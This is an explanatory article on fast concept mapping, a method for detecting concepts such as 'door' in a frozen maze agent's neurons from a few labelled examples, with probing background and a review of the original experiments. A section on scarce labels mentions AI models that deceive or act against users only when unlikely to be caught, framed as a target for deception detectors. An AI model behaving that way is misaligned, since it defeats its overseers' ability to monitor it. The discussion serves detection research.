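# Fast concept mapping: reading a concept out of a frozen network from a few labelled examples

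## What does it mean to read a concept out of a frozen network?

Fast concept mapping (FCM) is a method for detecting a concept, such as "door", in the internal activity of a trained neural network, using only a few labelled examples. Clay, König and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Fast Concept Mapping* for an agent that had learned to move through a simulated maze without any labels. The method defines a concept by the pairs of neurons most often active together in its examples, then checks whether new inputs activate those pairs. Clay, Pipa and colleagues (2024) published the journal version as *Development of Few-Shot Learning Capabilities in Artificial Neural Networks*.

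FCM is one of many probing techniques. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could recover properties such as sentence length or syntactic category from a layer's activity.

### The representation and the frozen network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using stored weights, and passes on a new list. These numbers are called activations, and the units that hold them are called neurons. The list of activations a layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input.

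The maze agent of Clay and colleagues takes in a colour camera image of 168 by 168 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 84,672 numbers. Four layers reduce these to a list of 256 numbers, h. The agent uses h to choose its next movement, and a researcher wants to know whether h alone is enough to tell if there is a door in the image.

Training rewarded the agent for reaching views that another network had failed to predict. It was never given the word "door" or asked to mark doors, so any information h carries about them is a by-product. The concept may show up only as a pattern across several of the 256 neurons, since there is no reason to expect one neuron to stand for "door" by itself.

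Freezing the network means no longer changing its weights. The researcher feeds in images, records h for each one, and does all further work on the recorded lists. This takes little compute and doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Freezing the weights also ensures that any concept the researcher finds was already in the network. If the weights could still change while somebody was testing for doors, the network might acquire a door detector during the test. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took the same precaution with networks that were still in training by blocking the training signal of their small classifiers from flowing back into the network. They called these classifiers "probes", a name still in use.

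### The linear readout

A readout, or probe, is a small classifier that takes h and gives an answer about the concept. The standard kind is linear:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of 256 weights, one for each neuron. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts this sum so that a score above zero can count as "door" and a score below zero as "no door".

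For example, a readout from three neurons might have w = (1.5, −1, 0.5) and b = −2. An image with h = (2, 0, 1) scores 3 + 0 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, so the answer is "door". An image with h = (0, 3, 1) scores 0 − 3 + 0.5 − 2 = −4.5, so the answer is "no door". Geometrically, each image is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, w is a direction in that space, and the boundary between "door" and "no door" is flat and at right angles to w.

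The weights are fitted to labelled images, some with a door (positive examples) and some without (negative examples). A common method converts each score into a probability of "door", computes a penalty that grows as this probability departs from the label, and adjusts w and b until the total penalty stops falling. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, which means that the search can't get stuck in a second-best solution and so can't be the reason a finished probe does badly.

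The same formula can also estimate a quantity. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted it to the activations of a robot-control network that takes in camera images and a written instruction, and used it to estimate how much of the robot's task remained. Not every readout needs this kind of fitting. FCM only counts which neurons are active together and uses no negative examples.

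### Testing on held-out examples

A linear readout on 256 neurons has 257 adjustable numbers. Given ten labelled images, it can almost always separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, even if the labels are random. Success on the examples used for fitting therefore means almost nothing. The test has to use held-out examples, which are ones not used for fitting. These should also differ substantially from the fitting examples. Two frames that the agent's camera took a fraction of a second apart are nearly the same image, so if one is used for fitting, the other is not a proper test of the readout.

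Accuracy can be a misleading way to score the test when a concept is rare. If one image in a hundred contains a door, a readout that always outputs "no door" is right 99% of the time. A common alternative is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering. Suppose three images with doors score 4, 2.5 and 0.5, and three without doors score 1, −1 and −2. Of the nine possible pairs of an image with a door and one without, only one is in the wrong order (0.5 against 1), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

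The constant b has no influence on the AUC, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. A readout can therefore have an excellent AUC and still give wrong answers because the cut-off is in the wrong place. The AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms come with the hits, which matters a great deal for rare events. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore also reports the share of positives that a probe catches when the cut-off lets through 1% of the negatives. Even that rate is generous, since it means 10,000 false alarms on a million harmless inputs.

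### Present, uniquely encoded, used

Suppose a door readout reaches an AUC of 0.95 on held-out images. People draw at least three conclusions from such a result, some much stronger than others.

The weakest conclusion is that *h* contains information about doors. This is justified, but we learn less about the network from it than it seems, because all the information *h* holds about the picture was already in the 84,672 pixel values, and further processing cannot add to it. The layers can only rearrange that information until a simple formula can extract it. The finding is therefore that a *linear* readout can recover doors from this layer, and Alain and Bengio claim no more than that for their probes.

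For the same reason, a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. You can convert one answer into the other if you know whose turn it is, so the information about colour was there, but in a form that a weighted sum couldn't extract. Other concepts don't lie along a line. For example, the survey cites work showing that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

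A stronger conclusion is that the concept has a *unique encoding*, meaning a pattern of activity that appears whenever a door is present and that nothing else produces. The AUC of 0.95 doesn't establish this. If every door in the labelled images had a lamp above it, a readout that responds to lamps would do just as well on held-out images from the same rooms, and the network might have no pattern for doors. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a similar example for their robot, in which a probe is supposed to estimate the height of whichever object the instruction mentions. If the target was a red mug in every training scene, the probe can succeed by always giving the height of the red mug, and only a change of instruction would expose this. Unique encoding matters for FCM because, according to Clay and colleagues, its readout "only works if the concept is encoded uniquely in the representation".

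The third conclusion is that the network *uses* the encoding, so that the agent would move differently if the door pattern were absent. A readout can't establish this causal claim because it only measures the network's activity without changing it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) treats this as an established point in the probing literature. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give an example from an image network trained to count simple shapes. In its final layers, a linear probe on the image patches that contain shapes recovers the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing the activity of those patches with activity from another image leaves the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe does poorly, but the replacement changes the answer. So neither presence nor use implies the other, at least when "present" means that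 a linear probe can read the information.

How much of this a user needs depends on the task. Presence is enough for an alarm that will only run in familiar rooms, even if the readout relies on lamps, but an alarm for unfamiliar rooms needs something close to a unique encoding. Anyone who wants to explain the agent's behaviour, or change it by editing h, needs evidence that the agent uses the concept.

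### Where the name comes from

Clay and colleagues named their method after fast mapping, a phenomenon in child development. The term goes back to *Acquiring a Single New Word* (Carey and Bartlett, 1978), which studied what children learn from hearing a new word once, in passing. The subjects were 19 three-year-olds at nursery school, who weren't told that there was anything to learn. A teacher would point out two trays, one red and one olive green, and ask the child to bring the "chromium" one, not the red one.

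About a week later, a different adult showed each child nine colours and asked for the chromium one. Eight of the 19 children chose olive, but so did 30% of a control group who had never heard the word, presumably because olive was the odd one out. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Asking the children whether various words were colours gave better evidence. Of the eight who understood this task, four accepted "chromium" and rejected the made-up word "tearval".

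Carey and Bartlett concluded that about half of the children had learned something from the single encounter, though usually only a fragment. Some knew that chromium was a colour but not which one. After two more encounters, ten weeks later, two children treated the word as a synonym for "green", and only one had fully mastered it. The original idea of fast mapping thus included both a quick, partial first link and a slow phase of filling it in.

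Later work made the first link look more fragile. *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants* (Horst and Samuelson, 2008) found that two-year-olds were excellent at picking out the object a new name referred to, but very poor at remembering the name five minutes later. They retained some names when the experimenters also labelled the objects outright. The number of new words also seems to matter. *From neural matter to rapid symbolic learning* (Tomasello, 2025) contrasts this result, in which the children met eight new words, with an earlier study in which people retained a single new word for a month.

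FCM doesn't share the weakness in retention, because it stores the definition of a concept as a list that doesn't fade. But it does share the dependence on earlier learning. Carey and Bartlett cite a dissertation by Mabel Rice on 11 children of about the same age who knew no colour words at all. They needed 85 trials on average to learn to say "red", and four of them still couldn't tell "red" from "green" after 1,000 trials. Constant, Pulvermüller and Tomasello (2023), in *Brain-constrained neural modeling explains fast mapping of words to meaning*, found a similar effect in a simulation of 12 brain areas trained to link words with objects and actions. Links formed after 1 to 10 joint presentations if the model had already been exposed to the words and their referents separately, and after 40 to 100 if it hadn't. In FCM, the network's long training provides this preparation, and the labelled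 examples only attach a name to something that is already there.

### Why few labels matter

Learning to detect doors in a simulated maze from five examples is convenient but not necessary, since a simulator can supply millions of labelled images. For some things that people would like to detect in AI systems, examples are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim consider a developer who has many records of a model behaving well and perhaps one to three verified cases of it acting against its user's intentions. Such cases may be rare because training has mostly removed the behaviour, or because the model misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught. The two researchers want to prepare for the second situation.

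Labelled examples of deception are hard to verify. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief to achieve some end. If a model is trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, its falsehoods look more like an automatic response than strategic deception. A model that lies inside a fictional scenario may just be playing the part the prompt assigned to it. To label either case, a researcher has to work out what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, usually by running many variations of the same situation. Each positive example can require its own investigation, and if there are only five, one labelling mistake makes a fifth of them wrong.

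Even good labels might not be enough. Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds of deception to use separate, purpose-built mechanisms with no common pattern. In that case, "deception" would have no single encoding, and a readout fitted to a few examples of one kind would not detect the others.

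## How does fast concept mapping work, step by step?

FCM finds and scores its pairs of neurons using only counting, dividing and adding, so you can work through a small case by hand.

### Deciding which neurons are active

FCM treats each neuron as either active or inactive for a given image. Clay and colleagues count a neuron as active if the absolute value of its activation is above that neuron's average. We write aᵢ(x) = 1 if neuron i is active for image x, and aᵢ(x) = 0 otherwise.

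FCM needs only a few labelled examples, but it also needs a good number of unlabelled images to estimate the 256 averages. The maze agent collects these images by moving around.

Each neuron's cut-off is its own average, so neurons with large activations don't dominate the rest. If one neuron's activations are ten times as large as another's, its cut-off is too. However, FCM only records whether the size of an activation exceeds the cut-off, and discards its sign and exact value. For a neuron with an average of 0.2, the values 0.21, 0.9 and −0.9 all count the same. A neuron that went strongly positive for doors and strongly negative for keys would count as active for both.

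In the maze agent, only about eight of the 256 neurons are active in a typical frame. The rule alone doesn't guarantee such a low number. If a neuron's activations followed a bell curve around zero, about 42% of them would be above the average size, and a frame would have roughly 109 active neurons. A count of eight means that most neurons stay close to zero most of the time and occasionally reach much larger values, so recording only whether each neuron is active keeps most of the important information.

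Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, makes the same point about a small language model for Python code that OpenAI released in 2025. By design, most of the 2,048 values a layer passes on are exactly zero for any given input. Wilam argues that an active/inactive mask therefore reflects real structure in the model. In an ordinary language model, where nearly all the values are nonzero, the same mask would be "an arbitrary cut through a dense distribution". You could still run FCM on such a model, but the result would depend much more on the choice of cut-off.

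### Building the definition

For each pair of neurons i and j, FCM counts the positive examples in which both are active. A set of 256 neurons has 32,640 possible pairs, but an image with eight active neurons adds to the counts for only 28 of them.

FCM then keeps the N pairs with the highest counts. Clay and colleagues call N the pattern complexity. FCM divides each kept pair's count by the total for all the kept pairs to get the pair's weight, wᵢⱼ, so the weights add up to 1.

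Suppose that there are three positive examples, which activate the neurons {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5}. The pair 1-2 appears in all three. The pairs 1-3 and 2-3 appear in two, and the other five pairs (1-4, 2-4, 1-5, 2-5 and 3-5) appear once each. With N = 3, the definition consists of

- 1-2, with weight 3/7
- 1-3, with weight 2/7
- 2-3, with weight 2/7

Neurons 4 and 5 are excluded. Each was active in only one example, so it probably had more to do with that image than with the concept.

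*Viviane Clay on Sparse and Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment* (2020), a notice for a talk at Numenta, described the idea as finding a "minimal set of co-occurring activations" for an object. In the 2021 paper, FCM doesn't look for a minimum, because the user chooses the size of the set, N. FCM fills all N places even if the examples don't have that much in common.

This makes the weights easy to misread. Suppose three examples activate {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. They share nothing, but with N = 3 the definition is three pairs with a weight of 1/3 each. Three examples that all activate {1, 2, 3} also give three pairs with a weight of 1/3 each. Only the raw counts differ, because each pair appears in one example in the first case and in all three in the second. When the network may not have learned the concept, these counts are worth checking before dividing.

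Wilam's procedure is useful here because it can fail to find any neurons for a concept. It keeps a neuron for a Python construct, such as the "for" loop, only if the neuron is active in a set share (20%, 50% or 80%) of 50 varied prompts, and only if this holds for each of 63 built-in objects that the construct can be combined with. If activity were random, few or no neurons would pass. Some neurons passed for each of the 106 concepts Wilam tested, at all nine combinations of settings.

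### Scoring a new image

For a new image x, FCM adds up the weights of the kept pairs in which both neurons are active. Clay and colleagues call the result the evidence for the concept:

E(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ(x) aⱼ(x)

The sum runs over the N kept pairs. The product aᵢ(x) aⱼ(x) is 1 if both neurons are active and 0 otherwise, so the evidence lies between 0 (no kept pair is active) and 1 (all of them are). If the evidence exceeds a chosen evidence threshold, FCM classifies the concept as present.

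In the toy case, a new image that activates {1, 2, 6} contains the pair 1-2 and gets an evidence score of 3/7 (about 0.43). An image that activates {1, 3, 6} contains only the pair 1-3 and gets 2/7 (about 0.29). An image that activates {1, 4, 6} gets 0, even though neuron 1 was active in every positive example and the pair 1-4 was active in one. With a threshold of 0.4, only the first image counts as containing the concept. Neuron 6 doesn't affect any of the scores because it isn't in the definition.

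Clay and colleagues give an example in which six of ten kept pairs are active and the evidence is 0.66. If all ten pairs had the same weight, the evidence would be 0.6, so the six active pairs must have been slightly more frequent in the examples than the four inactive ones.

Evidence falls quickly when neurons are missing. If a definition consists of all ten pairs among five neurons, with equal weights, an image that activates four of the neurons contains six of the pairs and scores 0.6. An image that activates three contains three pairs and scores 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 therefore requires at least four of the five neurons.

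The user has to choose N and the threshold, and Clay and colleagues varied both in their experiments. If N is small, the definition depends on a few very frequent pairs, so one unreliable neuron can badly distort it. A large N brings in pairs that occurred in only one or two examples.

### Why pairs?

A single neuron can be active for several different things. Clay gives an example in *Learning Semantically Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment*, from an earlier agent trained on a similar task. The agent earned rewards for getting through doors and could collect blue spheres for extra time. Clay looked at the neurons that processed the camera image and picked the one whose activity correlated most closely with the agent's estimate of future reward. Many of the images that activated it contained doors, and many contained spheres, so you couldn't tell from this neuron alone which of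 the two the agent was looking at. A second neuron that is active for doors and, say, keys would let you tell, because only doors activate both neurons.

Clay and colleagues also describe variants of FCM that count single neurons or groups of three. In the toy case, the single-neuron variant with N = 3 keeps neurons 1, 2 and 3. Their counts are 3, 3 and 2, so their weights are 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8. The new images then score as follows.

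| Active neurons in the new image | Evidence from pairs | Evidence from single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 6} | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| {1, 3, 6} | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | 5/8 ≈ 0.63 |
| {1, 4, 6} | 0 | 3/8 ≈ 0.38 |

The order is the same, but an image that shares only neuron 1 with the definition now gets partial credit. With groups of three, all three images score 0 because none of the positive examples contained 1-2-6, 1-3-6 or 1-4-6. Larger groups require a closer match, so they produce fewer false matches but miss more of the images that do contain the concept.

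### In what sense is it linear?

FCM is closely related to the linear probe, w·h + b. It in effect replaces the 256 activations with a list of 32,640 zeros and ones, one for each pair of neurons. The evidence is a weighted sum over this list, in which all but N of the weights are zero, and the threshold corresponds to −b. FCM is therefore an ordinary linear readout of the pairs, but it is quadratic in the individual neurons because it multiplies aᵢ by aⱼ. The single-neuron variant is linear in the individual neurons' zeros and ones. Neither version is linear in the original activations, because converting an activation to a zero or one is not a linear operation.

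An example from grammar shows what the products add. Suppose neuron 1 is active for a singular subject, neuron 2 for a singular verb, neuron 3 for a plural subject and neuron 4 for a plural verb. Sentences activate {1, 2} or {3, 4} when the subject and verb agree, and {1, 4} or {2, 3} when they don't. Given one example of each kind of agreement and N = 2, FCM keeps the pairs 1-2 and 3-4, with a weight of 1/2 each. Correct sentences then score 0.5 and incorrect ones score 0.

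No weighted sum of the four neurons can do this. The scores of the two correct sentences add up to w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + 2b, where b is the constant, and so do the scores of the two incorrect ones. So the correct sentences can't both score above zero while the incorrect ones both score below it.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found this pattern in language models. It first fitted linear probes for simple features, then combined their scores in a second, small formula. For subject–verb agreement, a formula that could multiply scores worked better than one that could only add them. On the combinations of features tested, multiplying three scores brought little further improvement. This is some reason to stop at pairs, though the evidence comes from fitted probes on language, while FCM's pairs come from counts of active neurons in a maze task.

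FCM can't represent every quadratic formula, because its weights come from counts and can't be negative. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes probes for harmful prompts that also use pairs of neurons, but fit each pair's weight instead of counting. In its example, Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters was asked for instructions to make a nuclear bomb. At layer 40, the pair of neurons 4830 and 2483 raised the "harmful" score by 0.005, as did the pair 4830 and 4916, while the pair 4830 and 1960 lowered it by 0.002.

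FCM can learn that a concept involves neuron 1 together with neuron 2, but not that it involves neuron 1 *without* neuron 2. Evidence never goes down when another neuron becomes active. In the extreme case, an image that activated all 256 neurons would get an evidence of 1 for every concept.

### What FCM does without

FCM needs a few images of doors and no negative examples to learn "door". This is convenient because "not a door" is an enormous category, and a probe fitted to poorly chosen negatives can learn something about that selection instead of the doors. But without negatives, FCM can't detect when one of its pairs is also common in images without doors.

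Wilam's study gives an idea of how much negative examples can reveal. For the 58 Python concepts with a recognisable keyword, Wilam collected prompts in which the keyword appeared without the concept, such as "break" in a comment or quoted text, and checked which of the concept's neurons were also active for them. Among strongly active neurons in the sixth of the eight layers, 10 of the 16 neurons for six simple statements, such as "break" and "import", were specific to the concept. For 34 built-in objects, such as "print", none of the 36 neurons were specific. A method using only positive examples would have accepted all 52.

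The user of FCM also needs negative examples later. To choose a sensible threshold, the user needs to know how much evidence images without the concept usually get. Measuring the false alarm rate also requires images labelled as lacking the concept.

FCM also doesn't optimise weights through repeated adjustments. It processes the positive examples once, and their order doesn't matter. There is no step size to choose and no risk of stopping too early. But FCM doesn't correct the weights if the definition performs badly. A frequent pair gets a high weight even if it doesn't help distinguish doors from other things.

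Clay and colleagues point out that adding a concept doesn't require any retraining. Each concept has its own list of pairs, so you can add a list for "key" without changing the list for "door". This is an advantage over a classifier that has to pick one answer from a fixed set of classes, because a new class there competes with all the old ones. Separate linear probes have the same advantage, since you can add one without changing the others.

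Adding an *example* to an existing concept is nearly as easy, if the user has kept all the counts and not just those of the N winners. In the toy case, a fourth example with {1, 2, 4} would raise the pairs 1-4 and 2-4 from one appearance to two, level with 1-3 and 2-3. A user who had discarded the earlier counts for 1-4 and 2-4 would miss this tie.

### Learning from a single example

With the fourth example added, the pair 1-2 has a definite place in the definition, but four other pairs now tie for the remaining two places.

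Ties are most severe when there is only one example, because every active pair then has a count of exactly one. An image with eight active neurons has 28 such pairs. If N = 10, the definition includes only ten of them, each with a weight of 1/10, and the counts can't determine which ten. Clay and colleagues don't state a rule for choosing in their paper. Anyone who wants to reproduce the one-example results exactly can check the code in the public repository linked from Clay's project page.

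The choice of pairs can matter a lot. Suppose the eight active neurons are A to H, and a program takes the first ten pairs in numerical order, as a sorting routine naturally might. The definition then contains the seven pairs from A-B to A-H, plus B-C, B-D and B-E. A new image that activates all of these neurons except G and H contains eight of the ten pairs and scores 0.8. An image that activates all except A and B also shares six neurons with the example, but it scores 0 because every pair in the definition includes A or B.

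Picking the ten pairs at random would avoid this preference for low-numbered neurons, but two runs on the same image could then produce different definitions. Keeping all 28 pairs would avoid the problem entirely, because any image with six of the eight neurons would contain 15 of the 28 pairs and score 0.54. The single-neuron variant also avoids it, because all eight neurons fit into the ten places.

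A second example makes the definition much less arbitrary. If the two images have five active neurons in common, those neurons form ten pairs with a count of two, which fill the definition without any ties. If they have only four in common, six pairs have a count of two, and the last four places must be filled from 44 pairs tied at a count of one. The six shared pairs then have three quarters of the total weight, so the arbitrarily chosen pairs can contribute at most 0.25 to the evidence.

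## What did the original experiments find?

Clay and colleagues tested FCM on three networks that turn an image into 256 numbers in the same way but were trained for different purposes. One was the maze agent, which was trained without labels. The others were an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild images, and a classifier, which learns to name the objects in them. With five labelled examples per concept, FCM did better on the agent than on the autoencoder for all six concepts, and about as well as on the classifier. FCM did poorly on keys and on doors that require them.

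### The maze and the curious agent

The agent learned in Obstacle Tower, a 3D game in which the player must find a way up a tower, floor by floor. According to *Obstacle Tower* (2019), a program generates each floor's lighting, textures, room layout and plan, so an agent can't get far by memorising a route. This variety is useful for testing a readout because the same type of door appears in many surroundings.

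The game gives 1 point for completing a floor. In an easier setting, it also gives 0.1 for opening a door, solving a puzzle or picking up a key. Since even these rewards are rare, the game's designers encouraged researchers to add rewards that come from the agent itself, such as curiosity. Clay and colleagues' main agent learned from curiosity alone.

This kind of curiosity reward relies on two small prediction tasks. After each movement, a *forward* model uses the movement and a compressed version of the previous image to predict the compressed version of the next image. The larger its error, the larger the agent's reward. An *inverse* model uses the compressed versions of both images to predict which movement came between them. Training on this second task favours details that depend on the agent's movements over details that change for other reasons.

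This reward encourages the agent to find doors and go through them, because each reveals a room that the forward model couldn't predict. Once the forward model has learned to predict a view, the reward for reaching it fades, and the agent gets more reward by moving on.

### What the comparison networks control for

The autoencoder also learned without labels, but it never had to act. Its only task was to rebuild the image from the 256 numbers. Walls and floors fill most of a typical image, so they matter far more to this task than a small object does.

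The classifier is a demanding comparison because it was trained on labelled images to tell the objects apart. Finally, Clay and colleagues ran FCM on random vectors, which contain no information about the images.

In *Data from Neural Network Training in the Obstacle Tower Environment*, Clay (2020) describes collecting the training images for both the autoencoder and the classifier by letting the trained agent move around the maze. This makes it less likely that the two networks did worse simply because they had seen less informative images. A program labelled the images, and the researchers cross-checked the labels by hand. The 2021 paper cites this collection for its trained models and labelled test images.

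### The test

The six concepts included keys and several types of door. Clay and colleagues left out two other labels, "no door" and "puzzle piece". FCM is badly suited to "no door" in any case, because it can only define a concept by activity that the examples share, and images without doors may not share any.

For each concept, the researchers drew five positive examples at random and built a definition from the ten most frequent pairs of neurons (N = 10). FCM then classified 250 images that contained the concept and 250 that didn't, counting the concept as present if the evidence exceeded 20%. They repeated this with 100 random draws of examples.

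The 20% threshold applies to pairs of neurons, not single neurons, so it is stricter than it may sound. If a definition consists of all ten pairs among five neurons, with equal weights, two active neurons form only one pair and give evidence of 0.1. An image therefore has to activate at least three of the five neurons to reach the threshold.

With unequal weights, a single pair can exceed the threshold by itself. If one pair was active in all five examples and the other nine were active in two each, the counts add up to 5 + 18 = 23. The frequent pair then has a weight of 5/23, or about 0.22, which is above the threshold.

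Half of the test images contain the concept, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The random vectors should score the same regardless of the threshold. If FCM finds the "concept" in 10% of them, it correctly classifies 10% of the positives and 90% of the negatives, which averages to 50%.

Averaging over 100 draws keeps the result from depending on a lucky choice of five images. Somebody who has only five labels gets one draw, though, and the average doesn't show how bad that draw could be. An average of 80% could mean that every draw gives 80%, or that half give 95% and half give 65%. Repeated draws also don't show how much the result would change if the agent were retrained from different starting weights.

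### Results with five examples

For each of the six concepts, FCM was more accurate on the agent's representation than on the autoencoder's or on random vectors. This is good evidence that the agent had learned something about these objects beyond what it takes to rebuild an image, but weaker evidence that acting in the maze was the reason, because the agent and the autoencoder also differ in other ways.

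Over 8,400 frames, an average of eight of the agent's 256 neurons were active, or about 3%. Nothing in the training required such sparse activity. Numenta also stressed in the notice for Clay's 2020 talk that sparse activity had emerged in the maze agent without being enforced.

The number matters because the threshold is fixed. Suppose an image is unrelated to the concept, so that each of the five neurons in the earlier definition is active purely by chance. If each is active 3% of the time, at least three of them are active together in about 3 out of 10,000 such images. If each is active 42% of the time, as in a network whose activations follow a bell curve, this happens in about 35% of them. FCM would then wrongly detect the concept in those images, even if the network had encoded it perfectly well.

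If the autoencoder's activity is denser than the agent's, some of the agent's lead may come from how well FCM and its settings suit the agent's activity, rather than from how much the agent had learned about doors. You could test this by fitting an ordinary linear probe to each network with plenty of labels. If the probes did equally well, the autoencoder would hold the same information in a form that FCM handles badly.

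The experiments did not include a network that learns from the agent's recordings without choosing any movements. Such a network could, for instance, predict the next image from the current one and the recorded movement. If it did as well as the agent, the prediction task would explain the agent's performance, rather than its control over the movements. By 2021 there were also stronger ways to learn from unlabelled images than an autoencoder, such as training a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture.

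The supplement to the 2021 paper extends the test to agents trained with external rewards. Such rewards can lead a network to treat different objects alike if they are of similar value to the agent. Clay had sorted the images seen by an earlier, externally rewarded agent into six groups, based only on how similar their representations were. Most images of doors to the next level ended up in one group, which also contained other rewarding sights, such as blue spheres and keys. To pick out the doors, FCM needs finer differences than this grouping captured.

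### How close did FCM come to full supervision?

FCM did about as well on the classifier's representation as on the agent's. This is the most surprising result, because the classifier had been trained with labels for the objects in the test. But similar performance doesn't mean that the two networks contain equal information about doors. The classifier's training only ensures that its output layer can separate the objects, not that each object reliably activates the same few pairs of neurons.

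The output layer did better than FCM, but it had learned from at least 200,000 times as many labels. FCM used 30 labels, five for each of six concepts. The output layer used 7.9 million according to the paper's text, or six million according to a figure caption.

The extra errors FCM makes compared with the classifier's output layer must come from the small number of examples or from FCM's simple rule, which discards the exact activations and can't give a pair a negative weight. They can't be due to missing information, because both use the same representation. For the agent, the output layer provides no such comparison, and some of FCM's errors may also come from what the agent failed to learn.

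The supplement also compares FCM with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. This classifier got five positive and five negative examples, twice as many labels as FCM. The extra labels add little effort, since almost any random frame will do as an image without a key. Because the number of labels is similar, this comparison gives better evidence of the value of counting pairs than the one with the output layer does.

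### Why keys were difficult

FCM did worst on keys and key doors, though it still did better with the agent's representation than with random vectors. According to Clay and colleagues, the results were poor because the agent hadn't mastered the use of keys in training and so had little need to represent them distinctly.

The design of the game and the reward makes this plausible. Clay notes that the agent doesn't need keys until level 5. An agent driven only by curiosity gets no points for picking up a key, and to an agent without one, a locked door is much like a wall. Pushing against it doesn't change the image, and the forward model soon learns to predict this, so the agent gets no reward for pushing. Only an agent that has learned to fetch the key first will find out that it can go through a locked door.

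But there are other possible explanations. A key takes up few pixels, and a key door may differ from other doors only in small details. Keys may also have been rare in the images the agent saw, in which case more of the same training would have helped even if the agent never understood what keys are for. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to train one agent until it regularly uses keys, then compare it with another that has seen keys just as often but can't pick them up. If Clay and colleagues are right, FCM should find keys much more easily in the agent that uses them.

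The poor result for keys is useful because it shows that FCM's accuracy depended on the concept. Five labelled images of a key didn't make up for what the network had failed to learn. A user who had tested FCM only on ordinary doors might have expected it to work for any object visible in the image.

### From 1 to 50 examples

Clay and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 1 to 50. FCM did better than chance even with a single example.

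This is impressive, because a single image doesn't show which active pairs belong to the door and which belong to the wall beside it. The definition can only work if a good share of the neurons that are active for one image of a door are also active for others. But on a test with a 50% baseline, an accuracy of 60% would count as "better than chance", and a detector that is wrong about two images in five has few uses.

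More examples make the counts more reliable, so pairs that were active by coincidence drop out of the top ten. Once the order of the most frequent pairs has settled, further examples hardly change the definition, and any remaining errors come from the representation, the threshold or the method itself. A fitted classifier can keep improving for longer because it can use additional labels to correct its weights.

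### Choosing N and the threshold

The effects of N and the threshold depend on each other. Raising the threshold can only change predictions from "present" to "absent", so it reduces both false alarms and hits. It improves accuracy on the balanced test only if it removes more false alarms than hits.

How strict a given threshold is depends on N, so anyone who changes N has to reconsider the threshold too. With N = 1, the evidence is always 0 or 1, and any threshold in between gives the same answers. With three equally weighted pairs among three neurons, one active pair gives evidence of 0.33, so two active neurons are enough to pass a 20% threshold. With all 28 pairs among eight neurons, an image needs six active pairs to pass 20%, which takes four active neurons.

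Clay and colleagues acknowledge that tuning these settings takes more than five labelled examples. FCM can therefore define a concept from five examples, but the whole procedure needs more. Even with 20 positives and 20 negatives, classifying one more image correctly changes the accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, which can easily exceed the real difference between two thresholds.

This is a modest problem within the maze, because N = 10 and 20% worked for all six concepts. A user could tune the values on doors and reuse them for a new object. The same values are much less likely to suit a different network, especially one with denser activity. A user with five labels and no related concepts to tune on would have to guess the values.

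### The journal version and later work

The journal version of Clay and colleagues' paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in January 2024. Its title no longer mentions fast concept mapping or "human abilities", but refers to "few-shot learning capabilities". Its abstract also opens a little more cautiously, describing standard supervised training as "quite different" from how humans learn, where the 2021 abstract had "very different".

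The 2021 paper gives most of its accuracies only in charts, so readers can rank the networks but can't compare FCM precisely with a method tested elsewhere. The scale of the experiments also limits how far the results generalize. All the images come from one game, whose doors share a designer even when the lighting and textures change. The networks are small, and 256 neurons is few compared with current models.

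There seems to be no independent replication. In a 2025 review, Tomasello cites the journal version as one of several models that first learn concepts and then attach symbols to them, but objects that such models rely on biologically implausible training and don't much resemble a real brain. This objection matters if FCM is meant to explain how children learn words, but not if the aim is to find a concept such as "door" in a network.

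A replication could start without training anything, because Clay's collection includes network weights and the activations of an agent, an autoencoder and a classifier for 4,000 test images. The collection's description refers to the earlier study, whose agent learned from the game's sparse rewards, so running FCM on those activations would also test whether the result depends on curiosity. Repeating the curiosity experiment itself would require the curious agent's weights or a new training run, preferably several, from different starting weights.

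## Why can a handful of examples be enough?

Five labelled images contain very little information about what a door is, so most of the information a readout uses must already be in the network.

### Most of the learning happens before the first label

One argument for this view starts from the fact that a child can usually work out roughly what "dog" means after someone points at one to five dogs. This is surprising given how many meanings are possible. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. Each possible meaning of "dog" assigns a yes or a no to every one of these images, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible meanings. Someone who considered all these meanings equally likely would need a label for practically every possible image, because the labels for some images would reveal nothing about the others.

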